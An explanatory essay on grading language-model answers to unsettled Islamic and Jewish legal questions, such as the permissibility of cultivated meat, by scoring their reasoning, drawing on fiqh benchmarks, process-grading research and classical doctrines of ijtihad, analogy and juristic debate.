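# Grading AI answers to unsettled religious-law questions by their reasoning

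## Unsettled religious-law questions and what a grader can score

Islamic law (fiqh) and Jewish law (halakha) cover worship, food, family life and commerce. Trained scholars have developed both over many centuries from scripture and earlier rulings, and both keep growing because believers ask about things the old texts never mention. Many people now put such questions to large language models. Researchers usually grade the answers by comparing them with existing scholarly rulings. When a question is so new that no ruling exists, a grader has to assess the reasoning instead.

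Cultivated meat is a convenient example. A producer takes cells from an animal and multiplies them in a laboratory until there is enough tissue to eat. The cells usually come from a living animal, and Jewish law forbids eating meat taken from one (*ever min hachai*). My Jewish Learning's *Is Lab-Grown Meat Kosher?* gives two answers to whether an observant Jew may eat a burger grown from such cells. The Orthodox Union (OU), the world's largest kosher supervising agency, holds that the ban makes the burger unkosher. The Conservative movement, in a paper it adopted in 2017, holds that the burger is acceptable for four reasons: the quantity of cells is tiny, only traces of the original cells remain in the product, their descendants grow outside the animal's body, and production may transform the cells so far that they no longer count as the same thing.

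A grader can't mark the conclusions without knowing whether the burger is kosher, which is the point in dispute. The reasoning gives the grader more to assess. Any competent answer has to identify the ban on meat from a living animal. An answer that permits the burger then has to explain why the ban does not reach cells that grew in a tank. The four Conservative reasons address that problem, even if a reader finds them weak. An answer that forbids the burger should address the claim that the cells have changed. An answer that permitted the burger because cattle farming harms the climate, without mentioning the ban, would be poor even if every rabbi later agreed with its conclusion.

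The *verdict* is an answer's conclusion, such as permitted, forbidden or obligatory. The *derivation* is the chain of sources, causes, comparisons and weighings that leads to the verdict. *Outcome grading* scores the verdict, and *process grading* scores the derivation. Process graders normally work from a *rubric*, a list of separately checkable *criteria*, usually with weights. One criterion could be "identifies the ban on meat from a living animal". Human experts can apply a rubric, but they are slow, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that applies the rubric to another model's answer.

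### Settled, disputed and unsettled

In Islam, a scholar called a mufti answers legal questions, and the answer is called a fatwa. In Judaism, a decisor (*posek*) answers them and may explain the reasoning in a written responsum. Committees also answer such questions, and an agency such as the OU consults several decisors before it takes a position.

Sunni muftis usually train within a school (*madhhab*), a tradition of legal method and doctrine. The four main Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and Sunni Muslims recognise all four as valid. The closest equivalents in Judaism are its movements, such as Orthodox and Conservative, and its communal traditions, such as the Ashkenazi, which differ in custom.

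A question is settled when the relevant school has an established ruling on it, even if other schools rule differently. For example, each school has a settled ruling on the funeral prayer for a person whose body is elsewhere, but the rulings differ. The Prophet Muhammad offered such a prayer for Najashi, the king of Abyssinia. The Hanafi and Maliki schools regard this as a privilege of the Prophet and do not prescribe the prayer for others. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do prescribe it, based on two authentic hadiths (reports of what the Prophet said and did), and they require evidence from anyone who claims a special privilege.

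An unsettled question is one on which the school has no established ruling. Muslim jurists call a new case of this kind a *nazila*, and cultivated meat was one. Malay Mail (2024) noted that Muslims in Singapore previously had no ruling on whether they could eat it, although the country had approved its sale in 2020. Muis, Singapore's Islamic council, acknowledged in the booklet *From Lab to Table* (2024) that classical texts may contain no specific reference to novel food and that scholarly opinion on it was still limited. Rabbi Menachem Genack, head of the OU's kosher division, likewise said in *High Steaks*, a summer 2024 interview in Jewish Action, that no explicit sources address the new product.

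Several bodies have since ruled on the question, but whether it is settled depends on what counts as a school's ruling. A fatwa answers a particular question for the people who follow the mufti or committee that gave it. It does not by itself become established doctrine in the Shafi'i or any other school. Recent rulings on cultivated meat illustrate this. *A review of the discussions on cultivated meat from the Islamic perspective*, in the journal *Heliyon*, urged the International Islamic Fiqh Academy to take up the matter because many Islamic countries cite its resolutions as the most recognised authority. The Academy did so in May 2025, and its *Shari'ah Ruling on the Consumption and Marketing of Cultivated Meat* (2025) permitted the product. The ruling's first condition appears to allow cells from a living animal of a lawful species. In December 2025, FoodBev reported that Malaysia's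 national fatwa committee had also permitted cultivated meat, but only with cells from an animal slaughtered according to Islamic law.

### How an answer key works

Outcome grading works well enough for settled questions, including those on which the schools disagree, provided that the question names the school. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called FiqhQA that is built on this principle. Its 120 questions are based on rulings from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the positions of the four Sunni schools side by side. Most are about worship and ritual purity, and some are about marriage and divorce. Each question exists in Arabic and English and has one answer per school, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. One question is about the funeral prayer for the absent, and a model that gives the Shafi'i ruling when asked for the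 Maliki position can be marked wrong using the answer key.

Six models answered the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged each answer against the reference, marking it correct or not and rating it from 1 (contradictory) to 3 (identical in meaning). In English, the best model was GPT-4o itself, with 46% of its answers fully correct; in Arabic the figure was 28%. It did much better on Hanafi questions than on Maliki ones in English (56% against 37%), and Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material.

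To check the judge, GPT-4o, two human annotators per language graded a tenth of the answers. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. The humans reached 0.82 with each other in English and 0.69 in Arabic, while GPT-4o's average agreement with them was 0.77 and 0.68. By the convention that Atif and colleagues follow, 0.8 is reliable and anything between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. Agreement between the Arabic annotators was therefore only just above the lower threshold, even though they had the right answer in front of them. Two mundane reasons are that the word *wajib* has a special technical sense in the Hanafi school but means plain obligation in the others, and that an answer could drop from a 3 to a 2 for adding correct but unrequested detail.

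The same model drafted FiqhQA's question-answer pairs, was tested on them and judged the results, so the evaluation could be circular. Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) raise a version of this objection in *IslamicMMLU*, where they criticize FiqhQA for relying on answers from a single language model. Their objection has some merit, but they overlook that the rulings came from a printed encyclopedia and that native Arabic speakers reviewed the pairs.

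For their own benchmark, Abdelaal and colleagues generated 4,000 multiple-choice questions on fiqh from a standard work on the four schools by the Egyptian scholar Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri. In 820 of them, the model must pick the ruling of a named school. One is about the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation. The correct answer is that it is a communal obligation, and the wrong options include the Maliki ruling (recommended) and the Hanbali ruling (an obligation on each individual). A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University reviewed a sample of 213 questions from the whole fiqh set and approved 207. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the 26 models in early 2026, answered 89% of the fiqh questions correctly. Models of that generation can evidently reproduce much established doctrine, or at least pick it out from four options.

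Another 800 questions name no school, and each of the four options is correct for a different school, so Abdelaal and colleagues could not score the answers for accuracy. They counted which school each model tended to choose and reported the result separately, as a measure of bias. When a question doesn't specify whose ruling to give, an answer key can help describe a model's tendencies but can't grade its answers.

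Neither benchmark gives a grader much reasoning to assess. The IslamicMMLU prompt asks for a single letter. In the part of the FiqhQA study that tests whether models admit ignorance, the prompts tell them to omit proofs from the Quran and the Prophet's example. This design is sensible for testing recall of known rulings, since a verdict alone is easier to match against an answer key.

### Where the key runs out

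The encyclopedias have no entry on cultivated meat, so a researcher who wanted to add it to such a benchmark would have to take a ruling from another authority, and the answer key would depend on which one they chose. On cells from living animals, a grader using the OU's position as the key would mark the Conservative paper's answer wrong, and vice versa.

The Islamic committees in Singapore and Malaysia and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy all permit the product, but under different conditions. An answer key that said only "permitted" would fit all three rulings, but it would also pass an answer telling a Malaysian Muslim that they may eat beef grown from a living cow's cells, which the Malaysian fatwa does not allow. Anyone adding the conditions to the key would have to choose between Malaysia's and the Academy's. Singapore's notice, *Fatwa on cultivated meat* (2024), sets a looser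 condition, that the cells come from a species Muslims may eat, while the country's certification rules, according to the Muis booklet, use slaughtered animals.

Choosing one school or movement does not solve the problem, because its own experts may disagree. One example is whether cultivated meat counts as meat, which matters to Jews who do not eat meat with dairy. According to Jewish Action, some of the authorities whom the OU consulted ruled that it is pareve, meaning neither meat nor dairy. Rabbi Hershel Schachter, one of the OU's advisers, considers it meat by rabbinic rule only, like poultry. Rabbi Asher Weiss, another adviser, considers it meat in the full sense. He cites a Talmudic story about two thighs of meat that fell from heaven, in which the sages asked only whether the meat was kosher, not whether it was meat. The OU adopted the strict view. But in the summer of 2024 it had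 still not decided whether chicken grown from the cells of a fertilised egg was meat or pareve. A benchmark written then would have had no OU ruling for its answer key, and graders could have relied only on the advisers' reasoning about the related question of whether cultivated meat is meat.

Verdicts alone also don't always show what a disagreement is about. The Forward reports that the OU's chief executive called a steak from the Israeli company Aleph Farms inherently unkosher, on the grounds that it was meat from an unslaughtered animal. Israel's Ashkenazi Chief Rabbi at the time, David Lau, had found the company's product kosher. Gross explains in *Kosher cheeseburgers?* that Lau based his ruling on the cells' origin in fertilised embryos, which he regards as separate from the mother and not as food. The two men disagree about whether such cells are an animal's flesh. A grader who sees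 only "kosher" and "not kosher" would miss this and would not know that Lau limited his ruling to Aleph Farms' process.

Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, points out that Islamic legal tradition treats principled disagreement (*ikhtilaf*) as an expected result of interpretation and distinguishes definitive from presumptive evidence, which leaves room for more than one view. A grader whose answer key lists only one of those views marks the others wrong.

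A grader could reward a model for declining to answer. Atif and colleagues tested this with prompts that told models to reply "I don't know" if they had any doubt. Under the milder prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the Arabic questions and got only about 1% wrong. Reporting that a school has no ruling on an unsettled question is accurate and useful, but the person who asked still has to decide what to eat, and a mufti or rabbi who receives a new question is expected to reason towards an answer. Atif and colleagues call wholly new questions the greater challenge because they require *ijtihad*, a jurist's own reasoning from sources and principles. A rubric can score that reasoning in a way that an answer key cannot. Researchers have begun to test reasoning more directly, in Islamic law with IslamicLegalBench and in secular moral dilemmas with MoReBench.

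### Process grading in mathematics

Early work on process grading of language models used math problems. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared models trained on school-level problems with feedback on either the final number alone or each step. Both groups of models got about the same share of final answers right. But models trained with feedback on the final number alone more often reached the right number through faulty steps, unless their training also used a learned grader that imitated step-by-step feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder competition problems. The researchers had people label individual steps, then trained one grader on those labels and another on final answers only. They used each grader to pick the best of many attempted solutions to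 each problem. The step-trained grader picked a solution with the correct final answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other grader.

That last comparison was possible because the problems had known answers. Lightman and colleagues could show that grading steps was worthwhile by counting how often it led to the right number, and their labellers could usually tell whether a line of algebra followed from the one before. The question of cultivated meat has no known answer to check against, and the individual steps are also matters of judgement. Two learned rabbis can disagree, for example, about whether meat from heaven is a fair comparison for cultivated meat. A score for the derivation therefore needs other support, most obviously similar marks from qualified people who read the same derivation. No published study appears to have tested this directly with muftis or rabbis, and the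 available evidence comes largely from secular law and moral philosophy.

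## How Islamic, Jewish and Catholic law judge a ruling by its method

Scholars of religious law have long judged rulings by how they were reached. Judges and jurists had to answer questions that scripture leaves open, and their colleagues needed a way to tell a respectable mistake from an incompetent one. Islamic, Jewish and Catholic scholars each developed doctrines for this. They differ over how much a good method excuses a mistake, but they largely agree on when it no longer does.

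### Two rewards for being right, one for trying

The best-known Islamic text on the subject is a hadith reported by Amr ibn al-As, a companion of Muhammad. In the translation of *Bulugh al-Maram 1400*, a judge who rules "having tried his best to decide correctly" receives a double reward if he is right and a single reward if he is wrong. The Arabic verb for trying one's best is *ijtahada*, from the same root as *ijtihad*. A gloss in the English version of *Sahih al-Bukhari 7352* defines a correct verdict as one that agrees with the verdict of God and his Messenger.

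The judge therefore earns one reward for the work of reaching a ruling and a second if the ruling is correct. On an unsettled question, a human assessor can examine only that work.

*Ijtihad* requires more than sincerity. In *Al-Ghazali on the Essentials of Interpretative Autonomy (Ijtihad)*, a translated excerpt from his treatise on legal theory, Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) describes a complete *ijtihad* as a search so thorough that the jurist senses nothing is left to find. He also lists what the jurist must know: about 500 legal verses of the Quran, the hadiths that bear on law, the points on which scholars have reached consensus, Arabic, and the rules of evidence. The jurist need not memorise the texts as long as he knows where to find them. He also need not master every field, so someone who knows inheritance law may rule on an inheritance question without knowing the hadiths about intoxicants.

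### Is every qualified jurist correct?

Muslim jurists disagreed about whether a qualified jurist (*mujtahid*) who follows the proper method can be wrong, and Kamali sets out the arguments in *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*. The Ash'ari and Mu'tazili theologians held that where the sources give no decisive ruling, every such jurist's reasoning (*ijtihad*) has a share of the truth. The founders of the four Sunni schools and many others held that only one of the competing views can be correct.

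Both camps cited the same Quranic verses (21:78–79), in which David and Solomon judge a case about sheep that strayed into a field at night. The founders' side took the statement that God "made Solomon understand it" to mean that only Solomon's judgment was right. Their opponents pointed to the rest of the passage, in which God gives both men discretion and knowledge, and argued that God would not have praised a man who had erred.

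Those who believed in a single correct answer also argued that the same act cannot be both lawful and unlawful for the same person at the same time. They noted that Muhammad's companions admitted they could be wrong. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, said of one of his inheritance rulings that if it was correct it came from God, and if not, the error was his own and Satan's. The other camp replied that a jurist must follow his own conclusion even when his peers disagree, and that this duty would be strange if the conclusion might be false. They added that Abu Bakr appointed Zayd ibn Thabit as a judge although the two were known to disagree. This argument is weak, because a ruler can appoint a judge he thinks mistaken on some points. Kamali sides with the majority, arguing that the hadith of the two rewards makes little sense if no qualified jurist ever errs.

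*The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* (2023) explains that jurists who said "every *mujtahid* is correct" were denying that an open legal question has a right answer. The slogan was less permissive than it sounds, because they still presupposed a qualified jurist and a conclusion that the relevant evidence supports. Most jurists believed that a right answer exists in the sight of God but that nobody can be certain of it, so they respected any position that a qualified scholar had reached after doing his utmost.

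A grader would have to check much the same things for either camp: whether the search was thorough and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But the camps would interpret a high score differently. For the camp that holds there is no right answer beyond what sound *ijtihad* produces, a sound derivation makes its verdict correct. The other camp holds that there is one, so if two excellent derivations reach opposite verdicts, at least one is mistaken, and the grader may be unable to tell which.

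Some Muslims would reject both positions. In his preface to Zysow's *The Economy of Certainty*, Robert Gleave explains that Zysow divides legal theorists into formalists and materialists. Formalists accept a merely probable rule if a jurist has derived it properly, while materialists require every valid rule to be certain. Most Islamic legal theorists have been formalists, but Gleave observes that the idea of a merely probable rule is losing its appeal in modern Islamic thought. A score for method will mean little to a believer who wants certainty about God's law.

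### Why one jurist's reasoning does not overturn another's

The respect jurists owed each other's reasoning also became a rule of procedure, usually worded as "one *ijtihad* does not nullify another". *The Historical Development of a Legal Maxim* distinguishes two actions that the maxim bars: a jurist cancelling his own decision after it has taken effect, and another jurist cancelling it.

A famous inheritance case, recounted in a note by Al-Ghazali's translator, shows how this works. A woman died and left a husband, a mother, three half-siblings on her mother's side and four full siblings. Umar, the second caliph, gave the husband half of the estate, the mother a sixth and the half-siblings a third, which left nothing for the full siblings. When the same situation arose two years later, one of the full siblings argued that even if their father were a donkey, they still had the same mother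 as the half-siblings. Umar changed his mind and let them share. According to the report that later jurists cite in support of the maxim, he also let his earlier decision stand.

The maxim offers only limited support for process grading. Its main purpose is stability, because heirs could never safely spend an inheritance if each new judge could reopen the case. A judge can leave a decision in force without approving of its reasoning. Still, the maxim implies that a judge's disagreement with a decision does not by itself show an error, and the same applies to a grader who dislikes a verdict.

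### Established sources and weighed opinions in the Talmud

Jewish law distinguishes more sharply between kinds of error. One passage of the Mishnah, the early rabbinic code on which the Talmud comments, allows a court to reverse its decision in a case about money. Another says that the decision stands and the judge must pay for the damage himself. The Talmud (Sanhedrin 33a) reconciles them by applying each to a different kind of error. If the judge erred about an established source (*devar mishnah*), his decision is void and the court tries the case again, but if he erred in weighing opinions (*shikul hada'at*), it stands.

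The Talmud's example of an error in weighing is a judge who follows one of two authorities in a dispute that nobody has formally decided, when judges generally follow the other. Washofsky, in *Re-examining Progressive Halakhah*, notes that it is not obvious why this counts as an error. A judge who contradicts settled Talmudic law would surely have ruled differently had he known the passage, but this judge may have known everything his colleagues knew. His decision remains valid because nobody can say unequivocally that it is not the law, yet he may owe compensation to the losing party.

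The same page of the Talmud discusses Rabbi Tarfon, who examined a cow whose womb had been removed, declared it unfit to eat, and had it fed to dogs. The sages at Yavne disagreed. A physician had told them that no cow left Alexandria with its womb, because the Egyptians did not want others to breed from their stock, so the animal could evidently live without one. Rabbi Tarfon expected to lose his donkey paying for the cow, but Rabbi Akiva reassured him that a recognised expert did not have to pay. The Talmud adds that his mistake was about an established source, since the Mishnah lists such an animal as permitted, so his ruling was not a defensible opinion even though he was exempt from paying.

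Jewish law can also treat two opposed views as legitimate while following only one. According to Eruvin 13b, the schools of Hillel and Shammai argued for three years, each claiming the law was on its side. A heavenly voice then declared, "these and these are the words of the living God", and added that the law follows the school of Hillel. The Talmud explains that Hillel's followers were gentle and modest, and taught their opponents' views alongside their own, even stating the opponents' first. It does not say that their arguments were better. The decision rested partly on how each side conducted the debate.

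Rabbis still disagree about how often a legal opinion can be proved wrong. In *AI and Jewish Law*, the law professor and rabbi Michael Broyde describes several schools of thought, including one that holds that logic can resolve most disputes. Another holds that logic can almost never show which side is right when great authorities disagree, and that the law needs secondary rules, such as following the majority. Broyde himself thinks practice best fits a looser view, on which very few opinions are definitively wrong and a decisor may rely on a minority view in a time of need. On that view, a grader who marked down every minority position would misrepresent how Jewish law works.

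### Arguments and authorities in Catholic moral theology

Catholic theologians faced a related problem in the confessional. Priests had to advise people who were unsure whether a moral rule applied to them, and the experts often disagreed. In 1577 the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina proposed that a person may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable, a principle that became known as probabilism. "Probable" here meant worthy of approval because the opinion had serious support, rather than more likely than not. The underlying idea was that a law does not bind if its existence is in real doubt.

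Theologians called an opinion intrinsically probable if good arguments favoured it, and extrinsically probable if respected theologians held it. Extrinsic probability allowed a confessor who could not judge the arguments himself to rely on people who could. Later manuals commonly accepted five or six learned authors as enough, provided they had reached the view independently. Their support could still be insufficient if the Church had ruled against the opinion or if they had not answered a strong argument.

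Critics attacked the reliance on authority in particular. Blaise Pascal, in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57, mocked Jesuit writers who could find an author to excuse almost anything. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that even slight probability was enough to act on. Stricter theologians allowed people to act against a possible law only if the opinion favouring freedom was more probable. In the eighteenth century, Alphonsus Liguori took a middle position that required the two opinions to be about equally probable.

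Al-Baqillani, a Muslim theologian who died in 1013, left less room for extrinsic probability. Omar Farahat reports on the Islamic Law Blog that al-Baqillani thought one can know an opinion to be valid from its evidence and argument, without knowing that anyone else ever held it. Farahat adds that juristic authority was more complicated in practice. The disagreement matters especially for new questions, because an opinion on one may have good arguments but no authorities supporting it.

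Probabilists also recognised cases in which good reasons are not enough because the result itself matters. In these cases, sound reasoning can excuse the person who erred, but it does not undo the harm. A priest may not use a doubtful form of baptism when a certain one is available, even if a respectable opinion supports it, because his good faith would not make an invalid baptism valid. Likewise, a hunter may not shoot at something in the bushes that is probably a deer but might be a person.

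### When the verdict proves the method bad

None of the three traditions excuses a scholar who contradicts a decisive source. Kamali lists the duty to pray and the prohibitions of theft and adultery among the matters that clear texts settle. A jurist who dissents on these commits a sin, and some scholars would call the dissent heresy. Al-Ghazali does not regard such matters as open to *ijtihad*. The maxim that protects one jurist's reasoning from another's does not protect a judgment that violates a definitive text or consensus. In Jewish law, an error about an established source voids the decision. In Catholic theology, an opinion that contradicts a defined teaching of the Church cannot be probable, however many authors support it.

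In these cases a grader can infer from the verdict alone that the reasoning is faulty. If an answer tells a healthy adult Muslim that the five daily prayers are optional, its reasoning contains an error, even if the grader can't find it. Process grading therefore can't ignore verdicts altogether.

Clever arguments are not enough to justify a ruling. Eruvin 13b also mentions a student at Yavne who could give 150 reasons why a creeping animal is ritually pure, although Leviticus plainly declares some of them impure. The Talmud praises his brilliance, but his arguments did not change the law. Language models easily produce plausible reasons, so a grader who counted reasons could reward a badly reasoned answer.

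It is harder to say which sources are decisive. When the rabbis in Sanhedrin 33a discuss what counts as an established source, Ravina asks Rav Ashi whether it includes the rulings of later sages, and then whether it includes their own. Rav Ashi answers, "Are we reed-cutters in a marsh?", meaning that it does. The category thus expands from the Mishnah to the speakers' own opinions. A grader who lets it expand this far will again be judging answers by their conclusions. Al-Ghazali's test for consensus is narrower. It requires the mufti to know either that some earlier scholar shares his view or that the question is new to his own age, and a truly unsettled question meets the second condition.

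In the case of cultivated meat, the ban on meat from a living animal is established law, so an answer that denies the ban is wrong about a source. Whether the ban covers meat grown from a few cells is a matter of weighing considerations. A single derivation can both misstate the law and weigh the considerations badly, so the grader has to sort the errors step by step.

### Can a machine's answer count as juristic reasoning?

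All these doctrines are about human scholars. In *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law*, Omran, Hassan and Hassan (2026) argue that language models do not perform juristic reasoning. They compared published evidence about models with the ranks of jurist in classical legal literature, and ran no experiment themselves. In their view, models can partly imitate a theorist who analyses legal texts, and they recall far more than a layperson. But the models fall short of a mufti, and of a jurist who decides which of a school's competing views is stronger.

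The objection is mainly that a model reproduces patterns of reasoning from its training data, whereas a jurist deliberates and takes responsibility for the person who asked. A jurist also considers that person's intentions, local customs, the degree of need and the ruling's likely consequences. Omran and colleagues cite the thirteenth-century Maliki jurist al-Qarafi, who told muftis to ask an inquirer from another region about the customs there and to rule by them, even against the standard books. They also cite al-Nawawi, who held that a skilled legal theorist without practical experience should not issue fatwas, because he may not fully understand the case.

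A grader can check whether an answer deals with the relevant sources without settling whether the model deliberates. Al-Baqillani's view that an opinion's validity lies in its evidence and argument supports this approach. Al-Ghazali's view also supports it, since he requires a mufti to be of good character before others may accept his fatwa but does not make good character a condition of sound reasoning. A corrupt scholar can therefore reason well, though the public should still not follow him. One could say the same of a machine, though Al-Ghazali never considered that case and assumed that a mufti is a Muslim. The hadith of the two rewards helps less, because its single reward is for striving, and it is doubtful that a model strives.

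Graders could test some of the claims in this objection. Omran and colleagues write that models do not weigh competing views and do not distinguish definitive from presumptive evidence unless the text states the difference. Their evidence includes a test on Islamic inheritance law in which leading models scored above 90% and open models adapted to Arabic mostly scored below 50%. These results show that ability varies widely between models, but not that all models are unable to weigh evidence. A rubric with a criterion for weighing evidence would test this more directly.

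No score can make anyone responsible for a ruling. Broyde cites Rabbi David Cohen's view that whoever issues a ruling must take religious responsibility for it and must give the answer that is right for the person asking. Ahmad warns that responsibility for chatbot answers is spread across developers, institutions and the people who select the data, and he recommends that Islamic scholars review and correct the output. Both concerns suggest treating a model's answer as a draft for a qualified jurist to correct, adopt or discard. Omran and colleagues take a similar position, recommending models as supervised tools for preliminary analysis. A high score would then mean that a draft deserves a jurist's attention, not that it is fit to send to the questioner. This addresses the concern about responsibility only when a jurist reads the draft, and many people who ask a chatbot about religious law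 never consult one.

Omran and colleagues concede that questioners can describe their circumstances in the prompt, but doubt that most people know which details matter. Broyde reports that Rabbi Hershel Schachter, one of the Orthodox Union's advisers on cultivated meat, has suggested that a model of Jewish law could learn to ask the right questions about need. A rubric can check whether an answer asks such questions or states its assumptions, but not whether the ruling suits the person, whom the grader has never met.

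Broyde tried something like draft review in 2023, when he asked ChatGPT 4.0 whether a *kohen* (a man of priestly descent) in a same-sex marriage may perform the priestly blessing, a question with no direct precedent. He gave the model the relevant Hebrew sources, and it produced an argument and a counterargument that he thought were good but could be improved. A friend pointed out that choosing the sources was already a large part of answering the question. This was one reader's impression of a model that is now several generations old, but it shows a scholar assessing a model's reasoning much as he might assess a student's.

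Broyde treated a second system, RavGPT, differently. It answered that the man may not give the blessing, and Broyde called this simply wrong, referring readers to his own longer article. He was grading the answer against his own verdict on a question without precedent. A process grader could have faulted the answer without taking a side. RavGPT argued that a *kohen* must observe restrictions on whom he marries, and that traditional Jewish law does not recognise same-sex marriages. But it never explained how a marriage the law does not recognise could break those restrictions.

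## Scoring the operative cause and the analogy

RavGPT never connected the rule it cited to the case in front of it. Muslim jurists usually make that connection by analogy (*qiyas*), extending the ruling of a settled case to a new one because the two share an operative cause (*'illa*). Chellan (2019), in *Masālik al-ʿIllah in the Convention of Qiyās*, calls analogy the most theoretically developed way of answering new questions in Islamic law. This helps a grader, because jurists have spent centuries listing the ways an analogy can go wrong. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tests models on identifying the cause and on applying an analogy.

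The textbook example is date wine. The revealed texts forbid grape wine, and jurists identify its power to intoxicate as the reason. Date wine intoxicates too, so the prohibition extends to it. Grape wine is the settled case, date wine the new case, intoxication the operative cause and prohibition the ruling.

*Unfolding Parallel Reasoning in Islamic Jurisprudence (I)* (Rahman and Iqbal, 2016) describes how a jurist decides whether a ruling extends to a new case. The jurist looks for a known case that falls under the ruling, searches for the property on which the ruling rests, and asks whether the new case has that property. If it does, the ruling extends to it. The result applies to a type of act, such as drinking date wine, not to a single instance of it.

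A model can easily write what looks like an analogy but lacks a cause. "Bitcoin is digital gold, so the rules for gold apply" has a settled case, a new case and a ruling, but doesn't identify which property of gold matters. Chellan quotes the fourteenth-century jurist al-Zarkashi, who wanted evidence from scripture, consensus or inference that a common link between two cases is the cause, where the link is not enough by itself. A rubric can therefore have one item for whether an answer names all four parts and another for whether it gives any evidence for the cause.

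### Evidence for the cause

Chellan follows the Yemeni jurist al-Shawkani (d. 1834), who listed eleven methods in order, from those all scholars accept to those they dispute most. Among earlier theorists, al-Amidi counted six and al-Razi ten. Five of al-Shawkani's methods are enough to show the range.

The strongest evidence for an operative cause is a text that states the reason for its own ruling. Siddiqui (2019), in *Jadal and Qiyās in the Fifth/Eleventh Century*, reports an example from the Shafi'i jurist al-Shirazi (d. 1083). Quran 59:7 assigns certain gains to the Prophet, orphans, the needy and others "so that" wealth does not circulate only among the rich. The Arabic particle *kay* introduces the reason, and al-Shirazi allowed no other interpretation of it.

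Consensus can also establish an operative cause. Jurists agree that a guardian manages a child's property because the child is a minor. Hanafi jurists applied the same cause to the guardian's authority over the child's marriage.

Chellan separates these methods from those that yield only a probable cause. One of the latter is suitability, which means that the proposed cause serves a recognised purpose of the law. Iqra Online's *Ways different approaches to discovering illah cause for qiyas amongst ahl al-sunnah* applies it to wine. Intoxication corrupts the intellect, which the law aims to protect, so a jurist may conclude that intoxication is the cause. The method's weakness is that an inventive writer, including a language model, can find a good purpose for almost any feature.

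A jurist can also find the cause by elimination, listing the features that could be the cause and rejecting them one by one until the most plausible is left. For example, people sell wheat by volume, eat it and store it as a staple, and any of those facts could explain a rule about wheat. Elimination can't find the right cause if the initial list omits it. A grader who knows which causes the schools have proposed can check whether an answer considered them.

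Jurists also look for co-variation, where a cause appears and disappears together with the ruling. *In Existence and in Nonexistence* connects this kind of reasoning with inference to the best explanation. Grape juice, for example, is lawful when fresh, unlawful once it ferments into wine, and lawful again if the wine turns to vinegar. Its power to intoxicate comes and goes at the same points, but so does the smell of wine, which nobody thinks is the reason for the prohibition. Co-variation therefore needs support from another method, usually suitability.

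The distinction between decisive and probable methods gives the rubric another criterion. An answer that infers a cause from suitability should present that cause as probable. If it presents the cause as certain, as though an explicit text had stated it, a rater can mark the error without taking a view on the verdict.

### Extracting, refining and verifying the cause

Jurists distinguish three tasks that a model's answer may conflate. They extract a cause when a text contains a ruling but no reason. They refine a cause when a text describes an incident and they must set aside the irrelevant details. They verify a cause when they already know it and need to find out whether the new case has it.

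The usual example of refining the cause is a Bedouin who told Muhammad that he had slept with his wife during the daytime fast of Ramadan. Muhammad ordered him to make amends by freeing a slave, fasting for two months or feeding sixty poor people. Nobody thinks it mattered that the man was a Bedouin, or that the woman was his wife. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists took the cause to be sexual intercourse during the fast. Hanafi and Maliki jurists refined it further, to deliberately breaking the fast, so they require the same penance from someone who deliberately eats lunch. A model that cites this incident should make clear how far it is refining the cause, because that determines whether eating requires the penance.

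Verification is often a question of fact. Komath (2024), in *Defeasible Reasoning in Islamic Legal Theory*, repeats al-Ghazali's example of a person giving the obligatory alms, who knows that the alms are for the poor but has to judge from appearances whether the recipient is poor. Whether a drink can intoxicate is also a question of fact, and a chemist may be better placed than a mufti to answer it. For the cultivated meat in the earlier examples, the expert might be a cell biologist. A panel of jurists grading answers about new technology may therefore need help with the verification criterion, even if it needs none with the others.

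Marking these tasks separately also helps show why a model scored low. The model may have chosen a defensible cause but misunderstood how a product works, or it may have understood the product but invented the cause.

### The classical objections as a checklist

Muslim jurists trained for formal debate (*jadal*), in which one side proposed an argument and the other raised recognised objections to it. Komath draws on two eleventh-century manuals, by al-Juwayni and al-Ghazali, and groups the objections to analogy under nine headings, with more than fifty-five objections in all when subdivisions are counted. Al-Amidi counted twenty-five objections to the cause alone, according to *The Qalb Objection to The Cause According to al-Āmidī*.

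The simplest objection denies a premise. Someone might argue that daily prayer should follow a rule about the Ramadan fast because both are acts of worship that involve only the body. An opponent can reply that an elderly person who cannot fast may give money to the poor instead. Fasting therefore sometimes involves wealth, so the proposed cause does not hold even for fasting, the settled case.

Inconsistency (*naqd*) means that the proposed cause is present in a case where the ruling does not apply. This is why jurists usually say that travel itself, rather than hardship, is the cause that allows travellers to postpone the Ramadan fast. A porter who carries loads all day in his home town suffers more than a traveller in a comfortable carriage, but he does not get the traveller's concession.

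An opponent can also object that the supposed cause has no effect on the ruling. If someone says that wine is forbidden because it is a red intoxicant, the redness makes no difference, since white wine is forbidden too.

Reversal (*qalb*) is harder to spot. Hanafis require a person on religious retreat in a mosque to fast. One of their arguments compares the retreat with the pilgrims' standing at Arafat. Staying in a place is not by itself an act of worship in either case, so the retreat needs something added, namely fasting. Shafi'is accepted the comparison but argued that because pilgrims at Arafat need not fast, people on retreat need not fast either. Both sides use the same settled case and shared feature but reach opposite rulings.

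A rubric can turn each heading into a question to which "yes" is the favourable answer, whatever weight that answer later carries:

| Classical objection | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Denial of a premise (*mumana'a*) | Does the settled case have the ruling and the cause that the answer attributes to it? |
| Demand for evidence (*mutalaba*) | Does the answer give evidence that this feature is the cause? |
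| Over-general cause (*fasad al-wad'*) | Is the cause specific enough to explain this ruling? |
| No effect (*'adam al-ta'thir*) | Would the ruling change if the feature were absent? |
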